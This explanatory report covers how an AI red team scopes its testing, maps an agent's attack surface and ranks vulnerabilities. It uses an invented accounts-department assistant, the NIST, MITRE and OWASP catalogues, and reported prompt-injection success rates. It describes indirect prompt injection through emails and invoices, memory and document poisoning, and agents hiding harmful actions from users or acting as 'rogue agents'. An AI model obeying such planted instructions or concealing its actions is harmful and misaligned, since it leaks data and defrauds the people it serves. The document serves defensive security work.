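# Deciding what an AI red team should test: attack surface, threat activity and the ranking of vulnerabilities

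## What does an AI red team do, and why must it choose what to test?

A red team is a group of people who attack a system with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The *red team* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers ordinary computer security. It describes a group authorized to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" in order to improve the defence by showing what a successful attack does and what works against it. An AI red team does the same to systems built around an AI model, usually a large language model, which takes in and produces text. Its members write hostile inputs by hand, run tools to generate many more, and try conventional hacking on the software around the model.

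*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team began by testing for conventional security flaws and for inputs that trick a classifier, a model that sorts things such as images into categories. In 2021 it still concentrated on application security. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and Microsoft's own Bing Chat in February 2023, along with products that connect a language model to databases, outside sources and other tools. Some of these products are agents, AI models that choose and carry out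 actions through tools over many steps. By October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products. Academic testing also moved from single hostile messages sent to chat models to attacks on agents that call tools, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026).

AI red teams and conventional ones have mixed less than this history might suggest. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) charted which stages of the work appear in 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. All of the AI papers and none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. But none of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when a team and its host agree on goals and limits and decide what to test. Publications are an imperfect guide to practice, though, and company teams certainly plan.

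### Benchmarks, scans and audits

People now use the term "red teaming" for many kinds of test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calls this usage overly broad and notes that automated methods make red teaming harder to distinguish from benchmarking.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring, so anyone can run it on several models and compare the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) describes benchmarks as a common tool that suits organisations short of time, expertise or resources but cannot meet every evaluation goal. Red teamers, by contrast, change an attack when it fails. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names this tailoring of the test to the particular system as a key advantage over benchmarks. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that red teaming takes much more human effort but can find new kinds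 of harm, whereas a benchmark measures only those already defined.

An automated test can be either red teaming or a benchmark, depending on whether the attack changes in response to the system. A script that sends ten thousand stock prompts to a model and reports a percentage is closer to a benchmark, even if its vendor calls it red teaming. Governments' evaluators also separate the two. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, leaves red-team testing out of its guidance, even the parts that testers can automate. It also warns that automatic grading draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can score.

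A vulnerability scan is even narrower. CERT/CC, a coordination centre for software flaws, explains on its page *Vulnerability Scanning* that scanning tools compare a system's configuration with a database of known vulnerabilities and do not replace the search for new ones. A scanner can detect that a mail server runs outdated software, but its database has no entry for how one firm's chatbot responds to an oddly worded invoice.

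*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. An auditor may read a red team's report and check that the firm fixed the problems the team found, without attacking anything.

### The parts of an AI system

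Suppose a firm gives its accounts department an AI agent, called the "example assistant" from here on. Each part of the system is ordinary. The assistant reads incoming email, searches company documents, keeps notes between sessions, sends email, and drafts payments for a clerk to approve. The firm rents the model from a provider and uses one third-party tool server, a service run by another company that gives the assistant extra functions.

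The model at the centre of the system runs on the provider's machines. Before each conversation, the firm's software gives it a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as "you handle supplier invoices" or "never disclose bank details". When a request comes in, the software also searches an index of company documents and pastes the best-matching passages into the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The assistant's memory works similarly, but the passages are notes the assistant wrote in an earlier session.

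Tools let the model take actions. To send an email, the model produces a structured request with a recipient and a message, and an ordinary program carries it out. The system also includes the rest of the firm's software and its cloud accounts: the mail server, the databases, and the access keys that let the assistant use them. All of this depends on a supply chain. The provider trained the model on data the firm has never seen, the firm's developers installed code libraries that strangers maintain, and the owner of the tool server can change the server at any time.

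The model receives the developers' instructions, the clerk's request, a supplier's email and last week's notes in one input, and it cannot reliably distinguish commands from material to work on. Indirect prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in content that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them as if its user had given them. For example, an outsider could email the example assistant an invoice that contains a sentence addressed to it. When the clerk asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail, the software places the invoice in the model's input. The model treats the sentence as an order and calls a tool, perhaps to search for confidential contracts and email them out. The outsider does not need to log in to anything, and the clerk's approval does not help because it covers payments, not outgoing mail.

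Such attacks don't always succeed, and success rates vary, but a defender has to plan for success. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that it may reveal any private information in that input. A red team therefore has to look beyond the model and ask what the assistant can reach once it is no longer following the firm's instructions, and what would stop it.

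A red team should look at the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists seven main ones. Outside content crosses one when it enters the model's input, and retrieved text and stored memories each cross another. Three more lie between an agent and its tools, its running environment and other agents. The seventh lies between the public registries that distribute software components and the developers who install them. The example assistant works alone, so it lacks the boundary between agents, but it may well have the other six.

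### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

The hidden sentence in the invoice is an attack on an AI system. Attackers also use AI as a tool against targets that may contain no AI. For example, a criminal can have a model write fraudulent emails or search a company's ordinary software for flaws. The draft Cyber AI Profile that NIST released in December 2025 covers three separate areas: securing AI systems, thwarting AI-enabled attacks, and using AI for defence. Barbara Cuthill, who helped write the draft, said that every organisation would have to deal with all three.

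A team hired to test the example assistant also has to consider attacks made with AI, because an attacker can have one model write hundreds of variants of a hidden instruction and keep those that work on another. AI help also changes which weaknesses deserve attention. Suppose the software that opens email attachments has a flaw that a specialist would need two weeks to exploit. If a model cuts the work to an afternoon, the flaw belongs much higher on the firm's list, even though the assistant hasn't changed. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that finding the high-risk vulnerabilities takes current knowledge of the attack surface, what attackers are doing across it, and how the offence–defence balance has shifted.

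The offense-defense balance compares the cost and speed of attacking successfully with the cost and speed of preventing it. The idea comes from military studies, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines it as the comparative investment each side needs to win. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) shows that the balance is hard to define for computers. Some writers mean money spent, while others mean damage done, the power to threaten, or inconvenience to defenders, and published cost estimates for offensive operations differ by six orders of magnitude. Lohn doubts that defining a single balance is feasible or even desirable, and thinks it is more useful to ask how AI shifts the balance. A red team can ask this about one kind of attack at a time, since the answer may differ between hidden instructions and flaws in a mail server.

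### Why nobody can test everything

The attack surface is all the points at which someone could influence a system or extract something from it. NIST's *attack surface* entry similarly covers points where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to cause a harm the owner cares about, so not every oddity found on the attack surface is one. The example assistant has a vulnerability if it will forward contracts to strangers, but the firm probably won't mind if it writes limericks on request.

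To tell the two apart, a team needs a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, what access they start with and which paths they could take. NIST's *threat modeling* entry defines the practice more abstractly, as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence of a system. Microsoft's team has its own scheme for describing the elements of a threat model.

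*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of the attack surface of agents, lists ten surfaces where an attack can begin. It distinguishes five classes of attacker: an outsider without special access, someone who controls content the agent will read, a supply-chain attacker, an insider, and someone who has taken over a service the agent relies on. It also lists seven goals, including data theft, fraud and lasting control. Roughly counted, that makes 350 combinations of one surface, one class of attacker and one goal.

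| What the team counts | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of surface, attacker and goal | 10 × 5 × 7 | 350 |
| Only typical pairings of entry route and goal, without other agents | 21 × 5 | 105 |
| The same 105 combinations, with 100 trials of each | 105 × 100 | 10,500 |
| Attacks that pass through two different surfaces in order | 10 × 9 × 5 × 7 | 3,150 |
| Attacks that pass through three different surfaces in order | 10 × 9 × 8 × 5 × 7 | 25,200 |

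The figure of 350 is too high in one respect, because many combinations make little sense. Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort entry routes into eight groups and note the usual goals of each, which gives 23 of 56 possible pairings. Two of those need a system with several agents, so the example assistant has 21 pairings, or 105 combinations, which a patient team could test.

But each combination covers any number of actual attacks, in different wordings, languages and file types. Testers have to repeat each attack, because an agent may resist it once and fail on the next try. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mention 100 trials per attack vector as an example of a fixed budget. They also observe that real incidents rarely depend on a single flaw, and the number of possible attacks grows very quickly when steps are chained. The attacker classes are coarse too, since they describe an attacker's position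 but not motive, for which Lohn uses six groups, from nation-states to thrill seekers. And when the provider updates the model, earlier results may no longer hold.

Automation helps a red team test more. Microsoft's team built a tool called PyRIT because its workload had made fully manual testing impractical, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say the tool lets the team cover much more ground. A machine can easily handle ten thousand runs, but someone still has to build a realistic copy of the firm's mail system, get permission to pose as a compromised supplier, and judge whether a strange result would hurt anyone. Bullwinkel and colleagues also leave ranking risks and designing attacks on whole systems to people.

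In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) find that existing practice nevertheless seems to aim mainly for a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", which the field calls coverage. They also report the criticism that in-house teams fall short of this because they lack diversity or independence, or favour the developer's own categories of harm over those that users would name. No team can achieve complete coverage, in-house or not, but the criticism still matters because a team that cannot test everything will tend to pick what it already knows how to think about.

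The team therefore has to choose, and it records its choice in the scope, which states what it will test, which attacker it will imitate, what access it will have, and what it will leave out. Sinha and colleagues explain that in conventional security, the red team and its host agree on this beforehand in rules of engagement, and the team concentrates its limited effort on the vulnerabilities with the highest risk. People disagree about how broad the scope should be. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start work before anyone has built the system and to question whether it needs AI at all. For the example assistant, the team would ask why it drafts payments, as well as whether a stranger can corrupt one.

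The choice also limits what can be concluded when a test finds no problems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, particularly when a team had little access or few resources. If the firm's red team spends two weeks on incoming email and finds nothing, the firm has learned something about incoming email but nothing about the tool server.

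## How can a red team map every place where an AI system can be attacked?

Nobody can prove that a list of entry points is complete, so a red team aims for a map with few gaps. In forward mapping, the team starts where outside influence enters the system and follows it inward until it reaches something worth protecting. In backward mapping, the team starts from the damage the owner fears and works out how anyone could cause it. The team can use both methods, since each tends to uncover things the other misses, and then compare the merged results with published catalogues of attacks.

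### Forward from the entry points

The team begins by listing everything that shapes what the system does. For the example assistant, the list includes email and attachments, company documents, the assistant's own notes, the clerk's requests and whatever the third-party tool server returns. It also includes things people rarely think of as input, such as the system prompt, which a developer can edit, and the code libraries, which change with each update.

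The team then decides which parts of the system it has to trust. Dehghantanha and Homayoun borrow the idea of a trusted computing base from conventional security. It consists of the components whose compromise would undermine the security of the whole system. Their base for an agent includes the model's weights (the numbers that hold what the model learned in training), its system prompt, the software that runs and restricts the tools, the store of passwords and keys, and the pipeline and storage for the company's own indexed documents. User input, outside content and tool results lie outside the base, and the software has to treat them all as untrusted.

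The model is in the trusted base because the firm needs its weights intact: an attacker who altered them could change every decision the assistant makes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also call the model an "untrusted code generator". Even an intact model can be fooled by a hostile email, so the software still has to check what the model asks for. In the example, the weights sit on the provider's machines, so the firm relies on a component it cannot inspect.

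The assistant's notes are harder to classify. A note that summarises a stranger's email deserves no more trust than the email, and the team should mark it that way on the map. Developers may think of such notes as the firm's own data because the firm's assistant wrote them.

The team next lists the privileged actions, which an attacker could not perform without the assistant's help. The example assistant can send mail from the firm's address, search confidential documents, save notes, call the tool server and draft payments. The team then looks for routes from each untrusted input to each of these actions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun draw the routes as a causal threat graph, in which the nodes are stages of the system and the arrows show how one stage influences the next. They label each arrow with the attacker's technique, the condition it needs and any defence that might block it.

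For a hostile email, one arrow runs from the message to the model. Its condition is easy to meet, since the clerk only has to ask about the morning's mail. Another arrow runs from the model to the outgoing-mail tool. For that attack step to work, the model must follow the hidden instruction and the tool must accept any recipient. The firm can do little to stop the model from following the instruction, but it can restrict which recipients the tool accepts.

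The survey's five attacker classes help the team check who could begin an attack along each route. In the example, two of the classes merge because an outsider without special access can reach the assistant only by email, and so is also someone who controls content the agent will read. This could be anyone who knows the department's address. A supply-chain attacker might tamper with a code library, an insider might edit the system prompt, and an intruder on the tool server would have taken over a service the agent relies on. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mostly consider insiders' mistakes, so a firm worried about a dishonest clerk has to add that case itself.

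They also describe five common routes, which they say account for the majority of observed exploits:

- A user's own request leads the model to misuse a tool.
- Instructions in outside content do the same, sometimes hours or days after the attacker planted them.
- One tool prepares the ground for another, with each step looking harmless by itself.
- A poisoned document enters the index and waits for a query that retrieves it.
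- One agent passes hostile instructions to others.

The last of these does not apply to the example assistant. The route through two tools deserves particular attention because document search and outgoing mail are each reasonable for an accounts assistant to have, but together they could let an attacker steal contracts.

To compare systems, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a number called privilege-escalation distance. It is the length of the shortest route on the graph from any untrusted input to any privileged action:

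PED = min dist(*u*, *π*), over all untrusted inputs *u* and all privileged actions *π*

Suppose the team draws the email, the model and the sent message as three nodes. A stranger's email is then two steps from a message leaving the firm. A payment takes four steps, from email to model, model to draft, draft to clerk and clerk to bank. The assistant's score is the smaller number, two. The measure normally counts every arrow as one step, however hard it is to cross, even though a higher score is meant to indicate more barriers. A clerk who phones the supplier about each new account number adds as much distance as one who approves everything. The team could also raise the score by drawing one component as two. The score is useful for finding very short routes, but not much use as a grade.

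A red team should map what an agent's permissions allow, because a map of what the agent usually does would go out of date quickly. ReversingLabs, a software security firm, cites Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, who points out that people can review traditional software as a fixed object, whereas an agent produces its behaviour afresh on every run. This counts against mapping in general, but permissions change only when someone adds a tool, widens an access key or connects a new source. Those changes are also frequent, so the team should date the map.

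### Backward from the harms

Microsoft's red team recommends starting from the impact an attack could have. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an attack by five elements: the system under test, the actor whom the team imitates, the tactics and techniques used, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. In one example, the system is an assistant that summarises a user's email. The actor is a scammer who sends a message with a hidden instruction, so that the summary contains a malicious link. The weakness is the model's difficulty in telling instructions from data, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malicious software when the user clicks on it.

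The actor in this scheme can also be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident, and Microsoft's team imitates these users. For the example assistant, one such user is a clerk who types an ambiguous request and gets a payment draft for ten times the right amount.

Impact comes last in the scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to start with it and work backward through the paths an adversary could take. They think this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a favourite attack technique. To predict impacts, a team can ask what the system can do and where people use it. Using a model to summarise patient records, for example, carries much greater risk than using the same model to help with creative writing.

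Knowing what the system can do also lets a red team skip some tests. A small model that cannot decode a certain text encoding will not follow instructions hidden in it, so testing for them would probably waste effort. New capabilities require more tests, and the example assistant could gain them without the firm changing anything, because the firm rents its model. If the provider switches to a version that reads images, any scanned invoice could carry instructions. The 2026 list of language-model risks from OWASP, a non-profit discussed below, now counts instructions hidden in images, audio and video as prompt injection.

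The accounts department probably fears a payment to a criminal's account most. The red team can work backward from that payment. The bank pays because the clerk approved a draft, and the clerk approved it because it looked right. The assistant got the account number in the draft from the invoice, a supplier record among the company documents, a note from an earlier session, or a result from the tool server. If the clerk checks drafts against the supplier record, someone who can change that record can put a false account number in the draft and make it pass the check.

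This exercise reveals an attack that forward mapping can easily miss. A criminal who has taken over a supplier's mailbox can send an ordinary invoice with a different account number, and the assistant does its job properly by copying that number into the draft. A team that looks only for text the model might mistake for a command would overlook this attack, because the invoice contains no hidden instruction.

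Contracts can also leak by several routes. The most obvious is outgoing email, but the assistant also sends text to the tool server whenever it uses one of the server's functions, and it sends everything it reads to the model's provider. It does both in normal use, without being tricked, so the team needs to find out what confidential text the server and the provider receive and who could read it there.

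Backward mapping works only for harms that someone has thought of, and Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that real-world impacts are often difficult to anticipate. It can also miss steps that do no damage by themselves. Dehghantanha and Homayoun help with this second problem by dividing seven attacker goals into outcomes and enablers. The outcomes are data theft, resource abuse and fraud. The enablers, which give an attacker more room for later steps, are gaining privileges, establishing a lasting foothold and compromising the supply chain. Making the system break its rules can be either. An owner asked to list fears will name mostly outcomes. Few would think to include an attacker planting a note in the assistant's memory, though the note could lead to several of the harms on the list.

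Forward mapping has the opposite problem. It finds the writable memory immediately, but also finds dozens of routes that lead to nothing the owner cares about. It is also poor at finding accidents, because it starts from who might be hostile.

### Joining the two

A test of an agent needs a starting point and an objective, and each of the two methods supplies one. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) use both. They give the agent a legitimate task, such as paying a bill, and place hostile text in something it will read. They also specify what the attacker wants and a reference path, the series of tool calls that would achieve it. The legitimate path for a bill might be to retrieve it, extract the details, verify the account, start the transfer and confirm the payment. The tester checks where the agent leaves the legitimate path and how far it then follows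 the reference path.

By recording the path, the team learns how far an attack got as well as whether it succeeded. If an attack started a transfer and stopped only because a tool returned an error, the team knows which step stopped it, and that this may have been luck. Zhu and Yang still define success by whether the attacker's objective is achieved, since an agent may reach it by a path nobody drew. Their set-up covers an attacker who plants one piece of content and cannot intervene afterwards. The diagram would need more steps to cover an attacker who sends a harmless email and follows up days later.

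If the owner fears a harm that the team can find no path to, either the system is well built or the list of inputs is incomplete, and the team should suspect the list first. An entry point that leads to no listed harm can stay on the map at low priority, in case someone later connects a tool that makes it dangerous.

Attack paths also tend to cross at a few places. After incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, researchers at the US non-profit MITRE matched the events to known techniques and mapped the steps of each attack. MITRE (2026) reports that this let the team identify "chokepoint" techniques on which attackers rely. In the example assistant, the routes from email, documents, notes and the tool server all pass through the model's input, and most of the damaging ones leave through outgoing mail or a payment draft. A team short of time can learn a lot by testing those exits,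 because a working restriction there stops many routes at once.

### The map of the example assistant

The table shows the merged map. Its last column adapts Dehghantanha and Homayoun's categories of persistence, which separate effects that last for a session from those that survive in an index, a memory, an access key or a software update channel.

| Entry point | Who controls it | What it can reach | How long the effect lasts |
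|---|---|---|---|
| Text in incoming email and attachments | Anyone who knows the address | Document search, outgoing mail, notes, payment drafts | One session, and again whenever the assistant reopens the message |
| Account number on an ordinary-looking invoice | A fraudster, or whoever has taken over a supplier's mailbox | The payment draft, then the clerk | One payment, or every later one if the number enters the supplier record |
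| Company documents and their index | Employees, and suppliers whose files the firm stores | Any answer or draft that uses the document | Until someone removes the document and updates the index |
| The assistant's notes | The assistant, and so anyone whose content it has read | Every later session that recalls the note | Until someone deletes the note |
| The clerk's requests | The clerk, or someone using the clerk's login | Everything the assistant may do, plus payment approval | One session, unless the assistant saves a note |
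| Draft payments awaiting approval | The assistant, and whoever is steering it | The clerk's judgement, then the bank | One payment |
| Tool server | Its owner, or someone who has broken into it | The model's input, and any data the assistant sends to the server | Until the firm disconnects it |
| System prompt and settings | The firm's developers | Every session | Until someone notices and corrects the change |
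| The rented model | The provider | Every decision the assistant makes | Until the provider changes the model again |
| Code libraries | Outside maintainers | The machine that runs the assistant, and its keys | Until the firm replaces the bad version and cleans the machine |
| Access keys | Anyone who obtains a copy | Mail and documents directly, without the model | Until the firm cancels the key |
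| Mail server and the software that opens attachments | Anyone who can send mail | The firm's machines and other accounts | Until the firm fixes the flaw and removes the intruder |

Incoming email appears in three rows because one message can attack in three ways. Its text can steer the model, its account number can mislead the clerk, and its attachment can exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. A team that listed email once would probably test only the kind of attack it knew best.

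The attacks in the library, access-key and mail-server rows don't depend on what the model does. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a team that ignores a system's conventional components will likely miss important vulnerabilities. They also warn that attacks developed against a model alone may not work on the finished product.

The duration column affects how the team runs its tests. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend resetting the system between trials so that one attack doesn't contaminate the next, which is sound practice for measuring how often an attack works. But a team that always resets will never see a planted note take effect the following week, so the notes and the document index need tests that run across several sessions. The durations are the least certain part of the map, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun found little research on how attackers persist and hide after they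 get in.

The team should assume that an attacker can draw much of the same map. OWASP's 2026 list advises developers to expect that outsiders will discover any hidden text the software gives the model, including the descriptions of its tools. An attacker who extracts those descriptions from the example assistant learns that it can draft payments and what format they take.

### How the published catalogues are made

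Catalogues of attacks are most useful after the team has drawn its own map. A team that starts from a catalogue will look for the attacks listed there, which may have little to do with, say, an AI system in an accounts department. The team can check a catalogue afterwards to find kinds of attack it forgot. The best-known catalogues come from NIST, MITRE and OWASP, which gather their entries in different ways.

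NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, is drawn from the research literature. According to the summary in OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), it covers types of machine-learning method, the stages of a system's life at which attacks occur, and attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. The newest edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), includes material on indirect prompt injection, agents and supply chains, and has an index for referring to individual attacks. In a presentation on this edition, Vassilev cited a search that found more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

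A taxonomy built from research papers reflects what researchers choose to study. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues, who found that most research on attacking machine learning concerns sophisticated methods, while real attackers tend to use simple ones. Among 100 web pages that had apparently evaded a phishing detector, the techniques included cropping and stretching logos. NIST's taxonomy is therefore a good source of precise terms and of attacks that are possible in principle, but a weaker guide to what criminals will try in practice.

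MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS, organises attacks by tactic, such as gaining access to a model, and lists the techniques that serve each one. MITRE compiles it from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. The same release added a maturity label that shows how much evidence supports a technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and the stronger labels are "demonstrated" and "realized". A red team can use the label to separate laboratory findings from techniques that attackers have used.

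ATLAS now changes faster than the other catalogues. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a move to monthly releases and a joint project with industry that helped update the catalogue and expand it by more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. It thanks 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and five banks. These companies give ATLAS access to incidents that are never published in journals, though it probably covers banks better than small firms that use rented models.

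OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes two lists of ten risks. It released the newest edition of its list for language-model applications on 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Earlier editions were based only on practitioners' judgement. For this one, the project also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that classifiers then sorted the 6,639 records that had enough detail. The practitioners' vote counts for three quarters of the weight and the incidents for one quarter, because the project's leaders did not want a single noisy year of data to override the vote.

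OWASP published its list for agentic applications in December 2025. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) say that hundreds of experts contributed and that a review board checked the result. Their launch post gives a named case for six of the ten risks, and they insist that none of the ten is theoretical, but the cases differ in kind. Their example of hidden instructions that take over an agent's goal is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Zhu and Yang describe how a crafted email could have used it to extract company data. This is strong evidence that the attack was possible, but little evidence of how often criminals try it.

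Agreement between the catalogues is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people worked on several of them. Apostol Vassilev and Hyrum Anderson, who helped write NIST's taxonomy, sat on the review board for OWASP's agentic list. So did two leaders of Microsoft's red team. The security company Zenity helped MITRE develop its techniques for agents, and its chief technology officer was also on the OWASP board. Anything these experts all overlooked could easily be missing from every catalogue.

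### Where the catalogues disagree

The sharpest disagreement is between the practitioner vote and the incident records behind OWASP's language-model list. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the incident records alone would have left it out of the top ten. Misinformation (false or misleading output that people or software act on) ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incidents, and it rose from ninth to seventh on the list. The vote and the records agreed much better on the disclosure of sensitive information, which stayed second, and on excessive agency (more tools, permissions or independence than the task needs), which climbed from sixth to third.

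In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP attributes the low number of recorded prompt injection incidents to security teams fighting the attack hard, so that fewer clean cases reach a public database. This may be right, but the count can't confirm it, because the number would also be low if victims seldom noticed the hidden instruction, or if the records described such attacks by their result, such as leaked data. Whatever the explanation, and whatever its rank elsewhere, prompt injection belongs on the example assistant's map because the assistant reads strangers' email. Measured success rates and severity scores, covered later, are better grounds than the incident count for deciding how much time to spend on it.

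The catalogues also differ in scope. NIST and MITRE describe what adversaries do, while OWASP includes failures that need no adversary, such as misinformation and, in the agentic list, "rogue agents" that act on their own against the owner's wishes. The clerk's accidental tenfold payment therefore fits naturally only in OWASP's scheme.

They also divide up the same attacks differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun compared their taxonomy with OWASP's 2025 language-model list and found that the list had no dedicated category for an agent's memory or for communication between agents. OWASP's agentic list has since added both. The 2026 language-model list treats instructions saved to memory as a form of prompt injection, while ATLAS has separate techniques for poisoning an agent's memory and its conversation history. OWASP now says that its language-model list covers models used as components and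 its agentic list covers models that act. Neither OWASP list is complete alone, and the example assistant needs both.

| Entry in the map | OWASP language-model list, 2026 | OWASP agentic list, 2025 | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in incoming email | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack | Indirect prompt injection |
| Company documents | Data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses | Memory and context poisoning | Poisoning of retrieved knowledge |
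| The assistant's notes | Prompt injection | Memory and context poisoning | Memory poisoning |
| Tool server | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply-chain compromise |
| Access keys | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse | Misuse of tools, exfiltration |

The ATLAS column follows the comparison by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who stress that such matches are conceptual rather than exact. Citations of OWASP's codes should include the year, because the codes can change meaning between lists. "LLM04" meant data and model poisoning in the 2025 list but means supply chain in the 2026 list, so an old test report can appear to cover supply chain when nobody tested it.

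### What none of them covers

Most other rows of the map also fit a category in the OWASP lists. The draft payment awaiting approval falls under "human-agent trust exploitation" in the agentic list, in which a person approves something harmful because the agent explained it confidently. A tampered code library falls under supply chain in both lists.

The ordinary-looking invoice with a criminal's account number doesn't fit well under any heading. It isn't prompt injection, because it contains no instruction. Misinformation is close, but that heading covers a model's errors, and here the assistant copies the number correctly. Accounts departments faced this fraud long before AI, and MITRE keeps a separate framework for fraudsters' tactics. The assistant can still make the fraud easier, because a clerk who glances at a finished draft may miss a changed account number that they might have noticed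 when typing it in.

A routine update to the rented model has no heading either. The supply-chain entries would apply if someone had tampered with the model, but a legitimate update involves no attacker for NIST or MITRE to describe, and none of OWASP's twenty headings is about updates. The firm therefore has to add this row to its map and decide which tests to repeat when the model changes.

Flaws in the mail server and the attachment software fall outside the AI catalogues simply because they are ordinary security problems. MITRE covers attacks on conventional systems in ATT&CK, the older catalogue on which it modelled ATLAS. Microsoft's team matches its techniques to both catalogues where it can. The division between the two is becoming less clear, since MITRE's *Updates* (2026) added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to ATT&CK that October. A team that consults only the AI catalogues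 would miss the last row of the example assistant's map, even though anyone who can email the firm can reach that part of the system.

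## How easily do the AI-specific parts give way when tested?

Most of the AI-specific parts on the example assistant's map have failed in testing, but how often they fail depends heavily on the model, the attacker and the setting. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts at a given attack that work against a given system. Some instead count the scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, which can give a much higher number for the same test.

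### Hidden instructions

An attacker needs only the example assistant's email address to plant instructions for it. In 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition to test such attacks, together with the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary job, such as sorting email or reviewing code, and let the participant write one piece of the content the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

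These percentages make the models look safer than they were. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The concealment rule also lowered the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but hid it in only about half of those. The 16% is more useful to a firm's red team, because an assistant that emails contracts to a stranger has leaked them whether or not the user notices.

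The organisers also reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), worked on Opus 4.5. The 95 attacks that the organisers published worked on Qwen but on no closed model. A red team that tries them on a strong closed model will probably see them all fail and learn very little from it.

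Newer models resist the competition's attacks much better. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) replayed the participants' attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and found, after correcting one grading error, that none worked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for 1,804 attacks from later rounds. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the rest. Anthropic announced the next release on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so these figures are one release old.

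But those tests reuse attacks that people wrote for other models, and an attacker who works on the model in question can do far better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that Google DeepMind built and tested in November. Sixteen AI agents work on the same hidden text, share what they learn, and make up to 320 attempts in total. In each of 100 invented scenarios, the target model uses tools to do a job while the attacker tries to make it call an unrelated tool. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attacker in 66 scenarios, while the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted it in one.

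The attacker's ability made a large difference. When Kurakin and colleagues built the swarm from any of three weaker Gemini models and allowed 150 tries, it never beat Gemini 4 Argon, but a swarm built from Gemini 4 Argon itself did so in 13 scenarios. A red team should therefore attack with a model about as capable as the best one a criminal could rent, because a clean result may otherwise only mean that the attacker was weak.

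### Why instructions and data are hard to separate

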